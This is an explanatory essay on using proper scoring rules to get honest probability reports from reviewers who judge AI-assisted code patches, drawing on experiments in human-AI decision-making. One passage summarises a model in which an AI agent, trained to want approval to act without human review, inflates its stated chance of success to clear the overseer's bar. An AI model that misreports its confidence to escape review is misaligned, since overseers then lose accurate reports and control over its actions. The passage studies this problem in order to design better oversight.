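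Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang emphasise in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) that AI advice can improve an expert's judgement only when it contradicts that judgement. They add that experts take longest to deal with contradictory advice, and that hospitals have abandoned some AI tools because of the extra time. They therefore argue that an AI adviser should withhold advice that is unlikely to be worth the expert's time. The log score gives reviewers a different incentive, because it also pays for messages that only make them surer of a decision they would have made anyway. Those payments may still be worthwhile if the team's stakes could change after the review.

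### Paying for value instead of accuracy

A team that knows roughly where its threshold lies can use the restricted log score described earlier, which counts any report outside a chosen range as the nearer end of that range. If the range runs from 0.85 to 0.95, Dev's reports of 0.99 and 0.60 count as 0.95 and 0.85. These are the true probabilities, and Dev now scores better than Cara.

But a reviewer who believes 0.3 then loses nothing by reporting 0.7. If the stakes later change and the threshold drops to one half, the team can't rely on its old reports to decide which rejected patches to review again. The team also has to choose the range. In the breast cancer example, the same model stayed ahead when Flores and colleagues shifted the limits moderately, but it fell behind as they widened the range toward all possible thresholds.

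The other approach is to pay the reviewer a share of the value the team gets. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, for a client who always follows the recommendation. In this setting, an ordinary scoring rule can reward the expert for recommending the worse action. Suppose the reviewer chooses which of two fixes the team will merge. Fix A works with probability 0.8 and fix B is certain to fail. If the team pays the log score for the chosen fix, recommending A and reporting 0.8 has an expected score of −0.5. Recommending B and reporting 0 scores 0, the best possible, even though both predictions are honest. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a similar example with the Brier score.

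They prove that every payment that avoids this problem amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. A fixed share is enough to make the expert recommend the best action. To learn how good the expert thinks the action is, the client can sell shares at a rising price. For example, suppose the reviewer can buy any number of shares, m, for a total of m²/2, and each share pays the value the team gets. With g = l = 1, a patch that is correct with probability 0.8 is worth 0.6 on average. The reviewer expects to earn 0.6m − m²/2, which is highest at m = 0.6, so the number of shares they buy reveals the expected value.

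The team can work back from the expected value of 0.6 to the belief of 0.8 only because there are two outcomes. With three or more, different sets of probabilities can have the same expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment of this kind can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal anything about the outcome beyond the expected value. The team also learns little about the patches it rejects. When the reviewer recommends rejection, the value is zero whatever happens, so reviewers with beliefs of 0.45 and 0.05 both buy no shares.

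Shares also expose the reviewer to the team's risks. If a faulty patch could cost $1 million, even a 1 percent share could cost the reviewer $10,000. A smaller share lowers that risk but gives the reviewer less reason to check the patch. The advantage of shares is that they reward information only when it can improve the decision, as in McCarthy's idea of selling the business to the weatherman.

If a team learns whether every recommendation was right, including the ones it rejects, it doesn't need shares to get honest reports. It can pay the log score and apply the threshold itself. The problem with fixes A and B arises because the reviewer's choice determines which outcome the team scores.

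### Poor beliefs or poor choices

People often make the final decision themselves instead of reporting a probability. Their decisions may be poor because they accept too much or too little of the AI's advice overall, or because they accept the wrong pieces of it. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the rate at which a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and they measure the loss from these two kinds of mistake separately.

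Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 patches, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 of these cases, the available evidence gives the AI a 0.9 chance of being right, and in the other 40 it gives the AI a 0.3 chance. An ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 60 cases and the reviewer in the 40, and is right 82 times on average. Someone who always follows the AI is right 66 times on average. If the reviewer follows the AI 70 times, in 45 of the 60 cases and 25 of the 40, the reviewer's final decisions are right 60 times on average.

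To divide up the shortfall of 22, Guo and colleagues ask how well an ideal decision-maker would do if they also had to follow the AI 70 times. They would choose the best 70 cases and be right 78 times. The drop from 82 to 78 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The drop from 78 to 60 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between 82 and 66, the most that combining the two sources of advice could add.)

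*Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar distinction using signal detection theory, which separates a person's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. The reviewer above follows 73 percent of the AI's correct advice and 65 percent of its incorrect advice, so they barely distinguish between the two.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did over-rely on it, but the reliance loss was tiny and nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss, so persuading them to trust the AI less would hardly have improved their decisions. In another, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Telling them the AI's accuracy worked better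 than highlighting the words that led to its prediction, mainly because it reduced discrimination loss.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people for both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction that a defendant would be re-arrested. No single probability cut-off explained people's yes-or-no predictions. When Guo and colleagues put both tasks on the same payoff scale, people did better at stating probabilities than at deciding. This is some evidence for asking reviewers for a probability and letting the team apply the threshold. Doing so would remove the errors people make when turning a belief into a decision, but it would not help reviewers who can't tell good advice from bad.

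### When a calibrated AI is not enough

Many AI tools show a confidence level with each recommendation, and designers usually try to calibrate it. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game with 703 participants to test whether calibration is enough for good decisions. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The participant also stated a confidence, then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could revise both answers. Participants gained 12 pence for each correct final guess and lost 12 pence for each wrong one.

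The AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated across the rounds, but the researchers varied how well it fitted with the participant's own evidence. In one group, the game tended to show participants black cards when the pile held more red cards than the AI's confidence suggested, and red cards when it held fewer. Participants in this group who became surer of red because they saw red cards often should have become less sure. In the other two main groups, the visible cards were either a fair sample or exaggerated the pile's true lean toward red or black.

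Participants in these two groups whose first guess was poor switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The researchers then adjusted the AI's confidence in the difficult group to account for how confident participants tended to be, but this improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The groups saw different cards, so the main comparison may partly reflect that difference, though the researchers adjusted for whether each first guess was good. Payment also depended only on the guess, so participants had no financial reason to state their confidence honestly.

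*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people act on the probabilities they see. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the forecasts barely changed how closely people's actions followed them.

The researchers then adjusted the calibrated forecasts using prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so a stated 90 percent might feel like about 80. The adjusted display therefore shows 90 percent when the real figure is about 80. People's actions followed these forecasts more closely, but their stated trust in the system did not change.

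Exaggerating a forecast so that people follow it more closely doesn't necessarily improve their decisions, and it can lower the score of a reviewer paid by the log score. If the assistant displays 0.9 when the true chance is 0.8 and the reviewer repeats it, the reviewer's expected score falls by 0.044. With a merge threshold just below 0.9, the team would also merge a patch it should reject. A team that applies its own threshold doesn't need the exaggeration, because it can use the calibrated figure directly.

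### Combining the AI's evidence with one's own

Suppose a reviewer starts with no view about a patch and reaches a probability of 0.8 after reading it, and the assistant also reports 0.8. If the two relied on independent evidence, the odds multiply from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the reviewer should believe 0.94. If they relied on the same evidence, the assistant's report adds no information and the reviewer should stay at 0.8. Treating shared evidence as independent is an error called correlation neglect. With a merge threshold of 0.9, a reviewer who made this error would report 0.94, and the team would merge a patch with an expected value of −1.

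Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that some distrust of the AI can offset this error. If the reviewer above gives the assistant's evidence half its proper weight, the odds are 8 to 1 and the reviewer's belief is 0.89, so the team rejects the patch. The report is still too high, and the log score would penalise it, but rejecting the patch is the right decision.

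Kong and colleagues examined data from ChatBench, a study in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with an AI's help. Accuracy rose from 61 percent alone to 82 percent with the AI, but people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect, in which people ignore any overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, but could not show how much of the overlap people noticed. The overlap was small, so double counting would have done little harm.

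The researchers also simulated a rule for cases where the person and the AI disagreed. It chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. For people working with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, the rule would have raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent, close to the 88.4 percent the AI achieved alone. For people working with a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, it would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues explain that people could read the AI's reasoning and sometimes spot that it was wrong, while the rule used only the person's confidence and the AI's record. Reviewers could take account of such clues if they were asked for their reports after reading the recommendation, which is a reason to ask then rather than before.

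*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment much closer to the patch example. In it, 1,501 people each judged 30 factual statements after seeing a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that each statement was true. Participants reported their own probability, and the researchers counted anything above one half as a verdict of "true". The payment combined 35 cents for each correct verdict with the binarized rule, so honest reports were best in theory.

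People's verdicts were right 73.5 percent of the time, and always following the AI would have given 73.3 percent. People did better than the AI when it was unsure, but they would have done better to copy it when it put the probability below 0.33 or above 0.69. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50 percent. The best arrangement the researchers found was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the others to people. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, this arrangement would barely beat letting the AI decide everything.

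Participants were also overconfident. They were wrong about 16 percent of the statements they called certainly true and 29 percent of those they called certainly false. This overconfidence did not harm their verdicts at a threshold of one half, because "true" is still the right verdict for a statement with an 84 percent chance of being true. But a team with a threshold of 0.9 that trusted these reports would accept statements it should reject.

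Kong and colleagues describe people as giving the AI's evidence too little weight, while Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants gave it about the right weight but gave their own evidence too much. The tasks were different, but part of the disagreement may come from what each team could observe. A yes-or-no choice depends on the relative weight of the two sources, so doubling the weight on one's own evidence leads to the same choice as halving the weight on the AI's. Stated probabilities can distinguish the two errors, because giving one's own evidence too much weight makes reports more extreme, while giving the AI's too little makes them more moderate.

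## What happens when the person gains or loses from acceptance itself?

So far the reviewer has cared only about the score, but many reviewers also care whether the patch is merged. Merging it may unblock their own work, and rejecting it may mean an awkward conversation and a second round of review. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster how likely rain is. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance is low and hire a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it. Under a proper scoring rule, exaggerating the chance of rain lowers the forecaster's expected pay, but the kickback may be worth more than the loss.

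In Boutilier's model, the expert's total payoff is the score plus a side payoff, which is whatever the expert gains or loses from the decision that follows the report.

### How far the report moves

Suppose the report also serves as the acceptance probability, so each increase in the report makes a merge more likely by the same amount. Few teams draw lots over patches, but a lead developer who gives the report some weight among other things has a similar effect. If a merge is worth k units of score to the reviewer, the expected payoff is

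p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r) + kr,

and the best report satisfies

(p − r)/(r(1 − r)) + k = 0.

The first term is the slope of the expected log score, which is zero at the honest report. The side payoff rises at the rate k, so the reviewer raises the report until the expected score falls as fast as the side payoff rises. With k = 0.5 and a belief of 0.6, the best report is about 0.704. The reviewer loses 0.025 in expected score and gains 0.052 from the higher chance of a merge. If the reviewer would rather avoid the merge, k is negative. With k = −0.5, a reviewer who believes 0.8 reports 0.694.

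A reviewer may instead share in the results. Suppose the reviewer gains 0.5 if a merged patch is correct and loses 0.5 if it is faulty. The expected side payoff is then 0.5(2p − 1)r, so k in the formula becomes 0.5(2p − 1) and depends on the reviewer's belief. At a belief of 0.8, k is 0.3 and the best report is about 0.840. At a belief of 0.2, k is −0.3 and the best report is about 0.160. The reviewer does better by reporting a more extreme probability than they believe, because this makes the draw more likely to merge patches they think are good and reject those they think are bad.

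This distortion disappears if the team also has equal stakes and replaces the draw with a fixed threshold, merging every patch with a report of at least one half and rejecting the rest. An honest report then produces the decision the reviewer wants. If the team's threshold is 0.9, the reviewer still has a reason to exaggerate, because they want a merge whenever their belief is above one half. Boutilier makes the general point that an expert needs no extra payment to be honest if they prefer the same decisions as the decision-maker.

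### Log and Brier compared

Under the Brier score, the same calculation gives r = p + k/2, up to a maximum of 1. With k = 0.5, a person whose belief is 0.6 reports 0.85, which is much further from that belief than the 0.704 they would report under the log score. But part of that gap comes from the units, because the Brier score is less curved than the log score at every belief. Doubling the Brier score gives both rules the same curvature at a belief of one half. The table uses the doubled version, with k = 0.5.

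| Belief | Report under the log score | Report under the doubled Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.135 |
| 0.20 | 0.306 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| 0.60 | 0.704 | 0.725 |
| 0.80 | 0.860 | 0.925 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 1 |

The two rules differ mainly when the reviewer's belief is near 0 or 1. Under the doubled Brier score, every reviewer with a belief of 0.875 or more claims certainty. Under the log score, rearranging the formula gives a stated chance of a fault of (1 − p)/(1 + kr). With k = 0.5, the reviewer understates the chance of a fault by a factor of at most 1.5 and never reports it as zero.

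Under the log score, a large side payoff distorts the report more when the reviewer's belief is low. With k = 2, a reviewer who thinks a patch has a 1 percent chance of being correct does best by reporting 51 percent.

### Why a different score does not solve the problem

A small exaggeration d raises the side payoff by kd but lowers the expected score by only about ½G″(p)d², where G″ is the curvature. When d is small enough, the gain is always larger than the loss. For a small k, the best exaggeration is about k/G″(p), which lowers the reviewer's expected score by about k²/(2G″(p)).

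Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove this for smooth, strictly proper scores in general and credit the core of the result to Boutilier. A more sharply curved score reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. They note that a penalty proportional to the report's distance from the truthful report could keep a person honest, because it has a sharp corner at the truthful report instead of being flat there. But a team would have to observe the reviewer's belief to apply that penalty, in which case it would not need a report.

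With a fixed bar for merging, the reviewer gets the whole side payoff once the report reaches the bar. Suppose the team merges any patch with a report of 0.9 or more. A reviewer who believes 0.8 expects to lose 0.044 by reporting 0.9, so the false report is worthwhile if the reviewer gains more than that from the merge. If the team pays a dollar per unit of score, 0.044 is less than five cents. With the earlier stakes of 1 and 9, the team loses 1 on average by merging this patch. If a merge is worth 0.5 to reviewers, everyone with a belief above about 0.505 will report at least 0.9.

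### Larger stakes, deductions and disinterested reviewers

The simplest remedy is to pay more for accuracy. Multiplying the score by 5 has the same effect on the report as dividing k by 5. In the first example, with a belief of 0.6 and k = 0.5, this lowers the report from 0.704 to 0.623. But larger stakes cost more, and they also pull the reports of risk-averse people towards one half, as explained in the section on money. The two distortions could roughly cancel for one reviewer but not for another.

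Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert an ordinary proper score minus whatever the decision was worth to the expert. If a merge is worth 0.5 to the reviewer, the team pays the log score and deducts 0.5 whenever it merges. The reviewer's total is then just the log score, so honest reporting is again the reviewer's best strategy. Boutilier proves that every payment that keeps such an expert honest has this form.

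The reviewer does not need to know the decision rule in advance. The team can announce the score and promise to deduct the value to the reviewer of whatever decision it makes. Hiding the rule without a deduction weakens the temptation to exaggerate, because the reviewer can't tell which reports would change the outcome, but a reviewer with a good guess about the bar will still exaggerate near it. Boutilier also suggests randomising decisions close to the bar, so that no small change in the report has a large effect, and argues that a sufficiently curved score could then make honesty optimal. By the slope argument above, randomising would reduce the exaggeration under a smooth score but not eliminate it.

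A deduction may drive reviewers away. A reviewer who expects the team to merge the patch anyway gets 0.5 by saying nothing. To ensure that taking part is never worse than this, the team must add a fixed fee of about 1.19 units, which covers the 0.5 and the 0.69 that a completely unsure reviewer expects to lose on the log score. When several experts with the same interest revise a forecast in turn, Boutilier finds that the total subsidy grows in proportion to the number of experts.

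The team also has to know what the merge is worth to the reviewer, who has an incentive to misstate it. Boutilier shows that a rough estimate still helps. If the team knows the value to within a range 0.02 wide and deducts a figure within that range, the reviewer can gain at most 0.02 by lying. Under the log score, a report that is d away from the reviewer's belief lowers the expected score by at least 2d², so the reviewer has no incentive to move a report by more than 0.1. Near a threshold of 0.9, where the log score is more sharply curved, the limit is about 0.065. Only misreports that cross the threshold affect the decision, so Boutilier recommends choosing a score that is most curved around the points where the decision changes. The log score does this fairly well for a team with a high threshold, since its curvature is 11 at 0.9 and 4 at 0.5.

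Separating the reporter from the decision avoids the need to estimate anything. If the report has no effect on the merge, the side payoff can't distort the report, but the team gets no help with the decision. In practice, the team can choose a reviewer who doesn't care whether this patch is merged. Boutilier similarly advises asking experts whose interests match the decision-maker's or are small compared with what is at stake.

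The team can sometimes correct the report instead of changing the incentive. If acceptance rises steadily with the report and the team knows k, it can recover the belief from p = r − kr(1 − r). With k = 0.5, a report of 0.704 implies a belief of 0.6. This doesn't work with a fixed bar for acceptance, because reviewers with many different beliefs all report exactly the bar.

### Setting the bar higher

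Lovén and Tarkoma ask what a decision-maker should do if it can't deduct anything and can choose only the approval rule. They consider an AI agent that reports its chance of succeeding at a task and asks for permission to act without human review. The agent's training rewards it both for accurate reports and for getting permission. They did not study a human reviewer who wants a patch merged, so applying their result to that case is an extrapolation.

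Their worked case uses the Brier score. Approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of score. The overseer breaks even on approval when the chance of success is 0.4, so it wants to approve exactly the agents whose belief is above 0.4. If it sets the bar there, an agent with a belief of 0.39 can report 0.4 instead, which lowers its expected score by only 0.0001. Any agent with a belief above 0.1 loses less by exaggerating to reach the bar than the 0.09 it gains from approval.

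So the overseer raises the bar to the point where an agent with a belief of exactly 0.4 would find it only just worth pretending. The cost of reporting r with that belief is (r − 0.4)², which equals 0.09 at r = 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma call this report the reserve. With the bar at 0.7:

- An agent with a belief of 0.3 would lose 0.16 by reporting 0.7, so it reports 0.3 and the overseer rejects it.
- An agent with a belief of 0.5 loses only 0.04 by reporting 0.7, so it exaggerates and gets approval.
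- An agent with a belief of 0.8 reports 0.8 honestly and gets approval.

The overseer makes the same decisions it would have made if it had seen the agents' beliefs, but agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 must exaggerate to get the approval the overseer wants them to have. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every rule that sorts agents perfectly leads to exaggeration. Only approval rules that ignore the report keep reports honest, and those rules cannot sort agents.

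In the Brier case, an approval probability that rises linearly from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7 sorts the agents as well as a sharp cutoff does. With a gentler slope, some agents just above 0.4 don't get full approval, but the loss is small when the slope is close to the required one.

For the log score, the reserve is about 0.610, the report at which the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.4 equals 0.09. Most of the apparent drop in distortion from the Brier score's 0.7 again comes from the units, since doubling the Brier score would lower its reserve to 0.612.

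The log score has a clearer advantage when the break-even point is high. Suppose the team breaks even at 0.9 and a merge is worth 0.05 to the reviewer. Under the log score, the reserve is about 0.969. Under the Brier score, a reviewer who believes 0.9 loses only 0.01 even by claiming certainty, or 0.02 under the doubled version, so no bar is high enough. The team could then only make approval less attractive, for example by approving claims of certainty only some of the time. The log score always has a reserve because a reviewer who is unsure expects an infinite loss from claiming certainty. Limiting reports to between 0.01 and 0.99 removes this guarantee. A reviewer who believes 0.9 can then lose at most 0.144 by exaggerating, so no bar is high enough if a merge is worth more than that.

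The reserve depends on the score, the break-even point and the value of approval, but not on how common good and bad patches are. That makes it attractive for an overseer who knows little about the cases ahead, but the overseer has to know what approval is worth to the agent. If it is worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, a bar of 0.7 lets through every agent with a belief above 0.3. If it is worth 0.04, the bar blocks agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.5. The value of approval varies among human reviewers and from patch to patch, so a single bar would be too low for some and too high for others.

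The result also assumes that the overseer uses the report only for the decision. In the Brier case, agents with beliefs of 0.45 and 0.65 both report 0.7. Anyone else who uses those reports to plan repairs or set an insurance premium will get the wrong numbers. Deducting the full value of approval from every approved agent's pay would restore honest reports, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that, wherever a reserve exists, it would not improve the approvals.

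### When checking takes effort

Researchers have measured several side payoffs in experiments on AI advice, although those described below did not pay a log score. The most ordinary one is effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can follow the AI or solve the problem alone. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and solving takes effort that costs e. If the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, following the AI is the better choice whenever

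a ≥ h − e/(reward + penalty).

With a reward and a penalty of 1 each and an effort cost of 0.2, someone who would be right 80 percent of the time without the AI should follow any AI that is right at least 70 percent of the time. This person understands the odds perfectly. Whether they rely on the AI too much depends on whether we use their payoff or the employer's, since the effort they save is a real gain that the employer doesn't see. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the debate judges faced a deliberate cost of this kind, a small penalty for each extra round.

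Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who solve a problem themselves and get it right. A bonus of e/h exactly offsets the effort, which is 0.25 in this example. They tested such bonuses on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and a rough level of confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. The baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The second group earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence for each correct answer they gave themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI's confidence was low.

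| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI answers accepted outright | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.643 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Accuracy where people and AI do equally well | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.599 |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Accuracy where people do better | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.573 |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
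| Rate of "solving" but giving the AI's answer | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.318 |

Both bonuses reduced reliance on the AI, even on images that the AI judged better than people did. On those images, acceptance fell from 73 percent to 30 percent with the fixed bonus and to 52 percent with the targeted one. In the targeted group, people accepted 45 percent of the AI's answers when no bonus was available and 10 percent when one was. People also reported more mental effort with the targeted bonus, and this increase accounted for about a quarter of the drop in completed images.

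The effects on accuracy are much less certain than the fall in reliance, which was over 1.3 standard deviations in both groups, too large to put down to chance. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that difference would ordinarily give a t-statistic of about 0.5, well within the range of chance. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, probably because their weighting of participants made the sample count as far larger than it was. The 7-point gain on images where people do better is more promising, but at 0.25 standard deviations it is also uncertain.

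The bonuses also created a new side payoff. Many people clicked to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer, and some later said they did this for the bonus. A team that rewards reviewers for disagreeing with the assistant, or for appearing to work independently, should expect similar behavior.

Under a log score, effort biases the report when the amount of effort depends on the decision. A reviewer who skips reading a patch gives a less informed report, but still an honest one. If rejecting the patch means writing a long explanation, though, accepting it saves effort, which acts like a positive k and pushes the report up.

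### Being seen to agree with the AI

Reviewers may also care how their reliance on AI looks to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. The workers chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, and could switch to the AI's answer. A human-resources specialist would then score each worker, and workers with higher scores had a better chance of being rehired at double the pay.

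The specialist saw how accurate each worker was and, for one of the two groups, also how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge them only on their expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. Even so, making reliance visible reduced switching from 30.5 to 26.2 percent, and accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. They were also no better at telling when to switch.

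Almog explains this with a threshold. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's, which is 0.85 here. If each switch has a penalty of λ, measured in accuracy, the worker switches only when their confidence is below 0.85 − λ. When their confidence is between 0.85 − λ and 0.85, they keep their own answer even though they think the AI's is more likely to be right.

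Almog later found that the penalty was real. Some rehired workers were asked to rate other workers, and each rater was paid according to the accuracy of a partner, who was more likely to be someone they had rated highly. The raters still marked workers down for using the AI. Three extra switches counted against a worker slightly more than one wrong answer did, which puts λ at a little over one third. A worker who expected that penalty would keep any answer they were more than about 50 percent sure of.

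Almog tried to ease the worry in a third group by telling the specialist that all the workers had strong records, and telling the workers that the specialist knew this, but it made no difference. When workers could choose a trait for the firm to praise in public feedback, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled if the feedback would also mention their use of AI. They seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy or unskilled. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog found that people followed the AI less when others could see them doing so, even though the observers had no influence over their pay.

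A reviewer whose manager can see how often they side with the assistant loses something by agreeing, so k is negative when the assistant recommends a merge. Almog's control group suggests a simple remedy, showing the manager the reviewer's scores but not their rate of agreement. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) considers a more surprising remedy, making the AI harder to interpret. In its model, this also makes the AI more persuasive, which normally makes decisions worse. But if people resist good advice in order to look competent, the extra persuasiveness can offset their resistance and improve decisions. That depends on the errors from persuasion and resistance being similar in size, which an employer would find hard to check.

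### Blame, cover and rivalry

Fear of blame can instead push people towards accepting the AI's recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers an extra loss when they reject a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may face an outcry if the defendant reoffends. The extra loss may also be psychological, if people treat the recommended action as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains.

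Suppose rejecting a sound patch carries a loss of 1 and merging a faulty one a loss of 9, so the patch should be merged only if the probability that it is sound is at least 0.9. The assistant recommends merging, and the reviewer would suffer an extra loss of 2 for wrongly rejecting the patch against that advice. This raises the loss from a wrongful rejection to 3 and lowers the reviewer's threshold to 9/12, or 0.75. A reviewer who puts the probability at 0.8 then merges a patch that the team would want rejected. If the assistant had instead advised rejection, and a wrongful merge carried an extra loss of 10, the threshold would rise to 19/20, or 0.95.

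The same fear distorts reports under the log score. Suppose the report again serves as the acceptance probability, and the reviewer loses an extra 0.5 units of score for being wrong against the assistant's advice. If the reviewer's belief that merging is right is 0.8, the best report is 0.851 when the assistant recommends merging and 0.783 when it recommends rejecting. Someone comparing the two reports would wrongly conclude that the assistant's message had changed the reviewer's belief, because the message changed only which error carries the extra penalty.

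McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should less often recommend the action that people lose more by overriding, and should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it lets people act on their own evidence without fear of overriding the algorithm.

There is some evidence of this effect in courts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright finds the results consistent with the recommendation giving judges cover, because a mistake harms a judge less if the judge can point to the algorithm.

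*Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) describes a decision-maker who wants to be right but, whatever they decide, would rather the AI were wrong. This is because they share the blame if both are wrong and look superior if only they are right. As a result, a better AI can lead to worse decisions.

Suppose one of two answers is correct 60 percent of the time, and a person's own evidence points to the right answer 80 percent of the time. The person scores 1 for being right, −1 for being wrong together with the AI, and −4 for being wrong alone. While the AI is right less than about 70.6 percent of the time, the person uses both sources, and near that level they decide correctly about 79 percent of the time. Once the AI passes that level, the larger penalty for being wrong alone leads the person to copy the AI every time, and accuracy drops to about 71 percent.

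These models assume that an AI can take some of the blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) tested whether observers assign responsibility this way. Participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher numbers put more on the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed advice to behave generously, the average rating was 37.5 for human advisers and 35.0 for AI advisers, so most of the responsibility stayed with the decision-maker in both cases. Participants did not punish decision-makers any less for following a human than for following an AI.

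## What if the outcome is seen only after acceptance, or the wrong outcome is recorded?

The patch example assumes that the team learns whether a patch was correct even after rejecting it. A doctor who dismisses an AI's diagnosis may still learn who was right from a biopsy or the course of the illness. But a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and most rejected patches never run.

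### Why reviewers would reject everything

Suppose the team scores only the patches it merges, and the report r serves as the acceptance probability. The reviewer gets the log score with probability r and nothing otherwise, so the expected payoff is

r[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

Log scores are never positive, so the best possible payoff is 0, which a report of 0 achieves. For a reviewer with a belief of 0.8, the expected payoff is −0.400 for an honest report and −0.186 for a report of 0.1. The reviewer therefore rejects everything, although someone certain that a patch is correct does equally well by reporting 1. A fixed bar for merging has the same effect, because any report below the bar has a payoff of 0. The team then sees no outcomes, so it has no evidence that the rejections were wrong.

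A fee for each merged patch doesn't solve the problem. With a fee of 1, a reviewer who believes 0.8 does best by reporting 0.865, because the fee acts like the side payoffs in the previous section. With a fee of 0.5, this reviewer does about as well by reporting honestly as by rejecting the patch, but someone who believes 0.9 exaggerates and someone who believes 0.6 still reports 0.

### Dividing the score by the chance of acceptance

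The standard repair is to merge every patch with some known, positive probability q and to divide the score by q. The reviewer gets the enlarged score with probability q and nothing otherwise, so the expected payoff is

q × (1/q) × [p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)] = p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

This is the original expected log score, so the honest report is again the best one. The probability q can depend on the report, as long as it is never zero. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the method to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if each has some chance of being graded and the less likely ones count for proportionally more.

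Suppose the team merges every patch with a report of at least 0.9 and a random 5 percent of the rest. A reviewer who reports 0.8 then has a one in twenty chance of being scored, and the team multiplies that score by 20. The multiplied score is −4.46 if the patch is correct and −32.19 if it is faulty. The average is still −0.500, but the standard deviation rises from 0.55 to 3.30.

This changes the report of a risk-averse reviewer but not a risk-neutral one. Under the exponential utility described in the section on money, dividing the score by q has the same effect on the report as paying 1/q times as much per unit of score. The reviewer who reported 0.75 instead of 0.8 would report 0.56 if the team merged 5 percent of patches regardless of the report.

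The team also has to merge some patches it expects to be harmful. Suppose the stakes are 1 and 9, as before, and 60 of 100 patches have a 0.95 chance of being correct while the other 40 have a 0.5 chance. Merging the first group gains 30 on average. Merging 5 percent of the second group, or two patches, loses 8 on average, more than a quarter of that gain.

A smaller q reduces this loss but makes the rare payments larger. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. They also calculate the lowest probability a budget allows. For example, if the unweighted payment could reach $5 and the team can afford $50, the action needs a probability of at least 0.1.

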